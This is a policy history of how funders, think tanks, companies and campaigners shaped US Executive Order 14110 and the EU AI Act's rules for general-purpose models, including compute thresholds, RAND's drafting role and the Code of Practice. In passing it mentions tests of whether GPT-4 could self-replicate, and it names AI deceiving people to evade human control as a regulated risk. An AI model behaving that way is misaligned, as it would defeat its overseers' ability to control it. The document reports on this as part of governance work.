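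The Senate AI Working Group, made up of the four hosts, published a "roadmap" for legislation in May 2024. It lists all the guests and links to their written statements, but there is no public transcript of what they said. The group had heard from more than 150 experts, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the roadmap made few calls for explicit guardrails and recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. That figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had chaired. Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had spoken at the privacy forum, complained that the senators had played down or ignored important public-interest values.

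When a Senate document repeats an unusual number from a commission's report, that is good evidence that the senators adopted it from the report. It does not prove that Schmidt's two appearances made a difference, because the figure had been public since 2021 and the senators already wanted to compete with China. The forums can have contributed little to Biden's order, because only two of the nine took place before he signed it. The forum on catastrophic risk took place five weeks afterwards.

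### Where the order's ideas came from

Most of the order's provisions on frontier models had appeared in public by the end of July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, published on 6 July, had 24 authors. Several worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such regulation would cover. Others worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security, both of which had Open Philanthropy grants. There were also authors from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, universities and the law firm Akin Gump.

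The paper gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail for the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread easily through theft or open publication. It proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and find ways to enforce the standards, possibly with licences. An appendix on how a law might define frontier AI offered 10^26 training operations as an example of a threshold. Company employees and foundation-funded researchers put that number forward together.

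On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies made the same commitments in September. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. In October it started a safety research fund of more than $10 million, with Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and two foundations among the donors.

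The commitments clearly influenced the order. The companies had agreed that their testers, or "red teams", would look for help with biological and other weapons, the ability to find and exploit software flaws, the effects of tool use, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. In the order, Biden told developers what test results to report until federal standards were ready. His list leaves out bias but includes biological weapons, software flaws, tool use and self-replication, in the same sequence and partly in the same words.

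Self-replication testing is probably the best-documented example of an idea that passed from the network concerned with catastrophic risk into the executive order, and it got there through AI companies. In March 2023 OpenAI disclosed that Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. In July seven companies promised to run such tests, and in October Biden's order required reports on them.

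### The 10^26 threshold

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) contains most of the order's provisions on frontier models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to order the commerce secretary to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The term covers general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health. The order gives three examples of the danger: help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. The last was the central worry of the network concerned with catastrophic risk.

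Developers of these models had to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model weights and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any dangers.

Because nobody can know a model's abilities before training it, Biden based the duties on the amount of computation used in training. Until the commerce secretary chose other criteria, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

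A common formula estimates the compute that a language model needs:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

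6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25

The developer of this model would have had nothing to report under the temporary rule, because the result is 10 per cent below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, and the duties would apply. Either model would be far above the EU's later threshold of 10^25. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 for this model, the same as the figure Meta published. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

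Owners of computing clusters also had to report those with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second or more in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster at that threshold, running perfectly, could reach the model reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of capacity, it would need about a month. The cluster rule therefore covered the machines on which a developer could train a reportable model in weeks.

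### RAND's money and access

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has advised the US government since the 1940s and runs four research centres for it. Jason Matheny became its president in 2022, after working at CSET and the White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In October Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million, also at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) reports that this money supported the same two programmes, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China. The year's grants totalled $16 million, compared with RAND's revenue of well over $300 million, most of it from the government.

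After Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million in 2024 for training and research, and it listed another $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in a later notice. Both grants came too late to have funded work on the order. The October grant came in the month of the signing, so only the $5.5 million from April, of the four grants, could have supported much of RAND's work on it.

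RAND did not need the grants to get policymakers' attention. *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023) lists Matheny as a witness on 8 March, a month before the first gift. He testified beside Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist at the centre of the controversy, had worked at both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Matheny's former colleague at CSET, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI. The gifts could have paid for staff time, but these personal connections would have existed without them. Open Philanthropy's earlier and much larger grants to CSET are more relevant to those connections.

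In December 2023, Politico reported on RAND's role. Ted Cruz summarised the article in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

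The two descriptions can both be true, since a recommendation can take the form of several pages of proposed text. Either way, RAND provided an information subsidy to the White House, and nobody disputes that it took part. It is still unknown how much of RAND's wording survived and whether officials had already chosen the policies when they asked for it.

Cruz also objected to RAND's ties to AI companies. Matheny had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, and Tasha McCauley, who held a part-time post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The letter described Matheny as a current trustee, although he had left in December 2023. He was, however, a trustee while RAND was advising on rules for Anthropic, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a donor's investment. Trustees hold no shares in the company, which removes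 the financial motive, but his loyalties were still divided.

Some of Cruz's other claims are wrong. Open Philanthropy was Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, not the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. The order's reporting duties covered only potential dual-use foundation models and very large computing clusters, so Biden did not empower officials to monitor every company that considered building an AI model. Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech, but its provisions on AI-generated content mostly ordered studies of labelling and detection, and guidance on labelling the government's own material. He also thought the order protected established AI companies, but the reporting duties fell on those companies, and Biden used the order to encourage the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers against unfair competition in AI.

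### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz's most specific claim was that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. All three witnesses that day came from think tanks (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023), and two of those think tanks, RAND and CSET, had received money from Open Philanthropy. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott warned that AI might soon let a lone attacker cause a pandemic, and asked for oversight of AI hardware, training and release.

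| Alstott's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 | Earlier public proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report large computing clusters, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Reporting, but no security standard; identity checks only for foreign cloud customers, through rules still to be written | The pause letter asked governments to track large clusters; President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021 |
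| Require security for models above a threshold, such as 10^26 operations | Developers describe their security but need not meet any standard; same threshold | *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10^26; seven companies promised to protect model weights |
| Require independent assessment of frontier models, with power to hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results; nobody may hold back a model | Altman's licences; *Frontier AI Regulation* |
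| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | None, apart from a scheme for AI errors in health care | Companies promised to share information on risks |
| Require checks on customers who buy synthetic DNA or machines that make it | A framework for voluntary checks, compulsory only for federally funded research | Federal guidance of 2010 |
| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a minimum length for dangerous sequences | Part of the same framework, with no minimum length | Federal guidance of 2010 |

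The order contains weakened versions of four of the recommendations. It includes no independent assessment of frontier models, no power to stop a release and no general safe harbour, so Cruz's claim is false as he made it. Alstott most wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration's review before a rocket launch, but the White House settled for reports.

Alstott suggested that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations a second, which corresponds to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. It would therefore have missed many clusters that Alstott wanted to cover. Section 4 of the order also addresses much that is not on Alstott's list, including deepfakes, openly published model weights and the security of power grids and other infrastructure.

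The number 10^26 is the closest match, but *Frontier AI Regulation* had used it ten weeks before the hearing. All six recommendations had some public precedent. RAND probably contributed by putting these ideas into a form that government lawyers could use and by vouching for them to former colleagues.

Comparing documents can't settle the matter. RAND's private drafts may have contained things that Alstott never mentioned in public. And if he was already helping the White House by September, his testimony may reflect choices that officials had made, in which case some of the influence ran from the White House to RAND. Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order. The drafts would be better evidence, but most presidential records stay closed to freedom-of-information requests for five years after a president leaves office, in Biden's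 case until January 2030.

### Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy

Critics such as Deborah Raji had feared that concern about extinction would draw attention away from present harms. The order is a good test of this because it addressed both. Section 4 takes up about eight of its 36 pages, as do the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy combined. Section 4 itself includes measures against AI-generated child abuse images and faked intimate pictures.

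In the 2023 executive order, Biden told the labour secretary to publish principles for employers on AI, and to make clear that employers who monitor workers with software must still pay them for all their hours. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. Other agencies had to write guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, on software that screens tenants, and on automated decisions about public benefits. The health department had to set up a system to record clinical errors caused by AI. On privacy, the White House budget office had to find out what personal data agencies were buying from brokers.

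The present-harms network's influence is also the easiest to see in the text of the order. Biden told the budget office to set compulsory minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a source for them. The order contains no comparable acknowledgement of RAND. The required practices include public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and human review of harmful decisions. The Blueprint had no legal force in 2022, but it became the basis for binding instructions to federal agencies. In March 2024 the budget office gave most agencies until that December to comply or stop using any systems that did not.

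Most of the new duties that Biden's order placed on companies, however, were in section 4 and concerned security. The sections on workers and civil rights relied on reports, guidance and enforcement of existing law, and the order only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. Part of the reason is that the Defense Production Act let Biden demand information for national defence. He had no similar statute for bias, although companies already had to obey civil-rights laws. The people worried about catastrophic risk had framed their concern as a security problem, which gave them access to stronger legal powers.

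Donors concerned with present harms were also increasing their spending. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Open Society, would put more than $200 million into AI work on subjects such as democratic rights, workers and corporate accountability. In a speech that day Harris argued that someone who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. The pledge came two days after the order and so cannot have shaped it, though several of these foundations had supported the field for years. It was more than twelve times what Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, but a fairer comparison is with Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI, which was far larger than its gifts to RAND.

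### Legal force and revocation

An executive order is an instruction from a president to the executive branch. Biden could direct agencies within the laws and budgets Congress had given them, but he could not create a licensing system or a new regulator. Under its final section, the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court against the government. Companies had to answer the commerce secretary's requests only because the Defense Production Act already authorized such requests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule with the 10^26 threshold, but never finalized it.

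President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the developers' reporting duties. His budget office replaced the rules on government AI that April but kept some of the Blueprint's practices, requiring testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" systems.

In June 2026 Trump, who had revoked the Biden order that RAND helped draft, signed a new order on advanced AI. It asked developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The main reason for the new order was fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks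 resemble those in Biden's order, and that it does not require licensing.

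## General-purpose models in the EU AI Act, 2018–2026

The European Union put its rules for frontier models into a statute, the AI Act, unlike the United States, where President Trump could revoke Biden's order in a day. The Act came into force in August 2024, six years after the EU first appointed experts to advise on AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, largely left general-purpose models out of its 2021 draft. The Council, where member governments negotiate, and the elected Parliament added them over the next two and a half years, while companies and campaigners lobbied both.

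### The expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI and then advise on policy and investment. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, counted 52 experts in slides for the European Parliament, of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger 2019). Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, added the business associations and put industry's total at 26. Metzinger must have counted those associations under academia or civil society, so consumer and rights organisations probably had fewer than ten seats. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) found six, though it counted 56 members in all.

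Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and named several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to EUobserver, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger recalled that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The April 2019 guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead.

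Metzinger was a disappointed participant, but he was not the only witness. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. DigitalEurope's head declined to comment. Industry's success was temporary, because the Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring by public authorities and restricted live facial recognition by police.

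The network concerned with catastrophic risk did worse in the group, and companies were not the main reason. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on AI systems that might escape human control or become conscious. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about such risks, recalled in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he had worked with Metzinger on passages that were later cut. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. The section shrank to a footnote saying that many members considered such risks unrealistic. The network lost even though Jaan Tallinn, the funder of catastrophic-risk research, was a member of the group.

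Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil-society members belonged to institutions that received money from large technology companies. Floridi said that funders had no influence on his work. Many AI ethicists, with or without company grants, shared his objection to talk of superintelligence.

### A law about uses

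The Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer's legal duties depend on the purpose it states for a product. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI and require checks before sale for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, education and policing. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems. Most other systems would be subject to few or no requirements.

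The same language model can write a poem, a medical summary or a rejection letter to a job applicant. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting such general-purpose systems into the law to putting a square peg in a round hole.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained minutes of the Council's meetings. Its report on them, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), quotes the Commission's reason for not defining general-purpose AI: "only high-risk use is regulated". The omission followed from the law's design, so lobbying isn't needed to explain it. OpenAI had released GPT-3, its first widely used language model, less than a year before the proposal, and few European companies were selling products built on it.

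The Commission's 2020 consultation is the best measure of what organisations wanted before the Act. It drew 1,216 responses, 505 of them from identifiable organisations based in the EU. On a scale from 1 to 5, concern about AI's dangers averaged about 3.9 among businesses and 4.6 among NGOs. Support for compulsory requirements averaged about 4.2 among businesses and 4.7 among NGOs. Businesses therefore accepted regulation but wanted less of it than NGOs did. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries, which fits what France and Germany did three years later. The questions covered training data, record-keeping, human oversight and liability, but not general-purpose models.

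### From exemption to duties

Two groups with different priorities noticed the omission early. In August, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) asked lawmakers to cover the full and future risks of AI, citing GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence as an example. In October, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote to Brando Benifei, an Italian member helping to lead the Parliament's work on the Act. Its *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* (2021) warned that leaving out systems "with indeterminate uses" would put fundamental rights at risk.

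Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, added an exemption for general-purpose AI to the draft Act in November 2021. A general-purpose system would fall under the Act only when someone gave it a regulated purpose. France, which took over as chair in January 2022, proposed that May that developers should meet some of the high-risk requirements and check their own compliance. According to the minutes, some governments welcomed this and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act entirely.

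The Future of Life Institute supplied legal text. Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first among ten subjects. Two months later, Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) set out a definition and three draft articles:

- Developers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and register their systems.
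- An outside body would assess each system before it went on sale.
- The original developer would count as the responsible "provider", alongside any company that adapted the system for a regulated use.

The institute's definition lists functions such as image and speech recognition, question answering and translation. Slovenia's draft had contained almost the same list six months earlier. In this case the wording passed from officials to campaigners, so anyone who compared only the institute's paper with later Council drafts would wrongly credit the institute with it.

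The institute's arguments in 2022 were about present harms and small companies. It cited anti-Muslim bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to kill themselves. It also argued, following the Dutch group ALLAI, that European start-ups could not by themselves make an American company's model comply with the law. One of ALLAI's founders was Dignum, who had helped remove the long-term risks from the expert group's guidelines. That June, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), an article by Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the institute's Risto Uuk, criticised the Council's first text for failing to address the harms of general-purpose AI.

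By July 2023, after ChatGPT and its own pause letter, the institute had changed its emphasis. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with AI pioneers' warnings about "the safety threat from advanced AI", though it also mentioned existing harms. The two networks wanted many of the same rules on this issue, even if their reasons differed.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute received Buterin's cryptocurrency in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the law, and describes the gift as "unconditional". The institute had already commented on the Commission's plans in 2020, so its interest in the law predated the gift, but the money probably made a long campaign in Brussels easier to pay for.

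The well-known figure of $665.8 million overstates what the Future of Life Institute had available for lobbying. Intellispect, a database of American tax filings, lists the institute's 2021 revenue as $549.5 million and its expenses as $16.1 million. Audited accounts that the institute filed in Germany's lobby register show that it gave $372.7 million to other charities in 2022 and ended that year with total assets of $11.8 million. The accounts also show 2023 revenue of about $5.1 million, well above the $625,000 that InfluenceWatch reports.

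The Future of Life Institute spent $8.6 million in 2024 on programmes other than grants, across all subjects and countries, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. The years differ and neither figure is for the AI Act alone, but the institute was clearly the smaller spender in Brussels.

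### What the companies asked for in 2022

The large American companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a high-risk use. In July 2022, Google told the Commission in a paper that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the rules would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech government, the next to chair the Council, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. In September the US government told the Czechs in its own paper that the proposed duties were very burdensome and in some cases impossible.

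Companies also lobbied through trade associations. BSA, a software group that Microsoft helped create, organised a letter against the rules. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Schyns that large companies had asked some of its members to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because exempting the big developers would leave small firms with the work of complying.

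Members of the European Parliament recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of them. Google had the most, with 28, followed by BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Two digital-rights groups, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, were also in the top ten, but the Future of Life Institute was not. The count covers every aspect of AI, and most members can choose whether to report meetings. Council diplomats do not have to declare such meetings.

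OpenAI's lobbying is better documented because *Time* published the paper it sent to officials. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used Commission records to describe a first meeting in Brussels in June 2022, at which three OpenAI employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. The company followed up in September with seven pages that made four main requests:

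- Officials should not classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves.
- They should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work.
- Developers should be able to make safety updates quickly, without a long new assessment.
- Minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should not count as high-risk.

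The negotiating position that Parliament adopted in June 2023 no longer contained the disputed amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the law had changed a great deal since then.

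These records show that OpenAI had access and gave advice, and that the text matched that advice. They don't show that OpenAI changed the outcome, since Google, Microsoft, the US government and several parties in the Parliament wanted much the same thing. They do qualify Sam Altman's public support for regulation. Eight months after the paper, he asked the US Senate to require licences for powerful models. The two requests are compatible, because he meant systems more capable than GPT-3. But in the same month he also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a remark he soon withdrew.

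### The Parliament after ChatGPT

The Council had agreed its own position in December 2022. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council accepted that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems but left the difficult questions to the Commission. Schyns considered the delay a win for large technology companies, although it also disappointed those who had wanted developers permanently exempted.

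ChatGPT came out a week before the Council's decision and made the delay hard to defend. In the Parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted any system of indeterminate use to count as high-risk. The liberal group wanted developers to meet only the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A conservative group proposed an exemption with the same wording as Slovenia's draft.

In April 2023, researchers and organisations concerned with present harms, including the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's research institute and Mozilla, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. It had more than 50 signatories. AI Now's director, Amba Kak, asked the EU in a Mozilla Foundation statement to treat general-purpose models as "high risk". The Parliament instead created a separate category for "foundation models", with duties to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the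 use of copyrighted material. OpenAI told *Time* that it supported the separate category.

### France, Germany and Mistral

The final negotiations nearly failed over these duties. The main opposition now came from European companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, which was founded in Paris in the spring of 2023. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article by Corporate Europe Observatory in Social Europe, credits O with a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

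In October, French, German and Italian officials met the technology industry to discuss cooperation on AI. Afterwards Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI. Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known developer of language models, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In November the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them. France had proposed binding duties for these developers only 18 months earlier.

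Mistral's founding and O's work for it fit the timing of France's reversal well. The French government also had its own reasons, since France had just gained a company that might rival American ones. O's contacts with ministers are harder to check than OpenAI's with the Commission, because no comparable paper or minutes have become public. After the negotiations ended, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Some members of the Parliament then asked whether a supposed European champion had been serving an American company's interests. Nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

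The Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules. That September The Future Society, a policy non-profit that began at Harvard and had staff working on the Act in Brussels, had proposed a tiered system with the heaviest duties for the most capable models. Spain, by then chairing the Council, proposed a tiered compromise in October. Negotiators agreed on a tiered system early on 9 December, after three days of talks. This sequence is consistent with The Future Society having influenced the outcome, but tiers were also an obvious compromise between rules for every model and rules for none.

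### The two tiers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of freely available open models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Both the catastrophic-risk and present-harms networks could find their concerns in that definition.

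The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because they have many business users. Developers of models with systemic risk must:

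- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and attack.

The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations probably covered only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini when negotiators chose it. Mistral's models at the time were well below it. By 2025, dozens of models had passed it. The final talks were closed and left no public minutes, so it is unclear who first proposed the number.

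The sources of the Act's introductory notes are easier to trace. The notes list risks for developers to consider, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city". Much of this comes almost word for word from a code of conduct that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023, which built on the American companies' voluntary commitments of that July. Self-replication thus reached European law much as it had reached Biden's order, through the companies' commitments, without anyone needing to lobby Brussels for it.

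| Element | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties for model developers | Future of Life Institute, Irish Council for Civil Liberties, AI Now, Mozilla | Adopted |
| High-risk status for all general-purpose models | Greens, the Left, AI Now | Rejected |
| Duties only for companies that put models to high-risk uses | Google, Microsoft, the US government | Rejected, though most high-risk duties still fall on those companies |
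| Assessment by an outside body before sale | Future of Life Institute | Rejected; developers evaluate their own models |
| Voluntary codes in place of binding duties | France, Germany, Italy, Mistral | Rejected, but following a code is one way to comply |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | The Future Society, the Parliament's negotiators | Adopted |
| Lighter duties for open models | Mistral and other open-model developers | Adopted below the systemic-risk tier |
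| Copyright policy and training summary | Creative industries, the Parliament | Adopted |

Nobody got everything they had asked for. The large American companies avoided high-risk status, their main worry in 2022, but were still regulated. The present-harms groups lost the argument over high-risk status but gained documentation rules that might help others find bias.

### Writing the Code of Practice

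The Act states the duties in a few sentences and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a straightforward way to show that they comply. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the model rules, appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups:

- Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright.
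- Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risk.
- Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce it.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of large technology companies, chaired the group on risk management inside companies.

Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. He and Bengio, who both gave priority to catastrophic risk, took a direct part in the drafting, and Anderljung's employer had Open Philanthropy grants. Other vice-chairs were academics with no such record.

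About 1,000 people took part in plenaries and workshops. Euronews (2025) reported findings by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl that model developers had also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The two groups called this a structural advantage that had weakened the rules. The advantage was real, but the Parliament and Council had partly written it into the Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up codes and gives civil society a supporting role. Drafters also needed developers to tell them which tests were possible, which was a good reason to hold the workshops but a weaker reason for excluding other participants.

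Meta attacked the second draft of the EU's AI code as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also opposed the code, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

The most important change was to the list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess. The first draft, of November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had become one of the risks that developers only had to consider. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission was watering it down under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.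 Benifei and others objected in particular to making it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept four risks that developers must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but may conclude that there are none. Loss of control, a footnote in 2019, was now on the compulsory list, but discrimination, a central concern of the 2019 guidelines, was not. The drafts do not show who asked for the change. Companies wanted a shorter list. The Act's definition of systemic risk may also have contributed, because it covers risks specific to the most advanced models, and less advanced AI can also discriminate.

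About two dozen companies had signed the code by the beginning of August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. In early July, Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but announced a week later that the company would sign.

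### Enforcement and simplification

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began.

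The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Benifei complained that the EU had learned of July's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively (quoted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai; Gao, 2026, *EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Substantive Enforcement*). The Future of Life Institute still follows the law closely, and its newsletter reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

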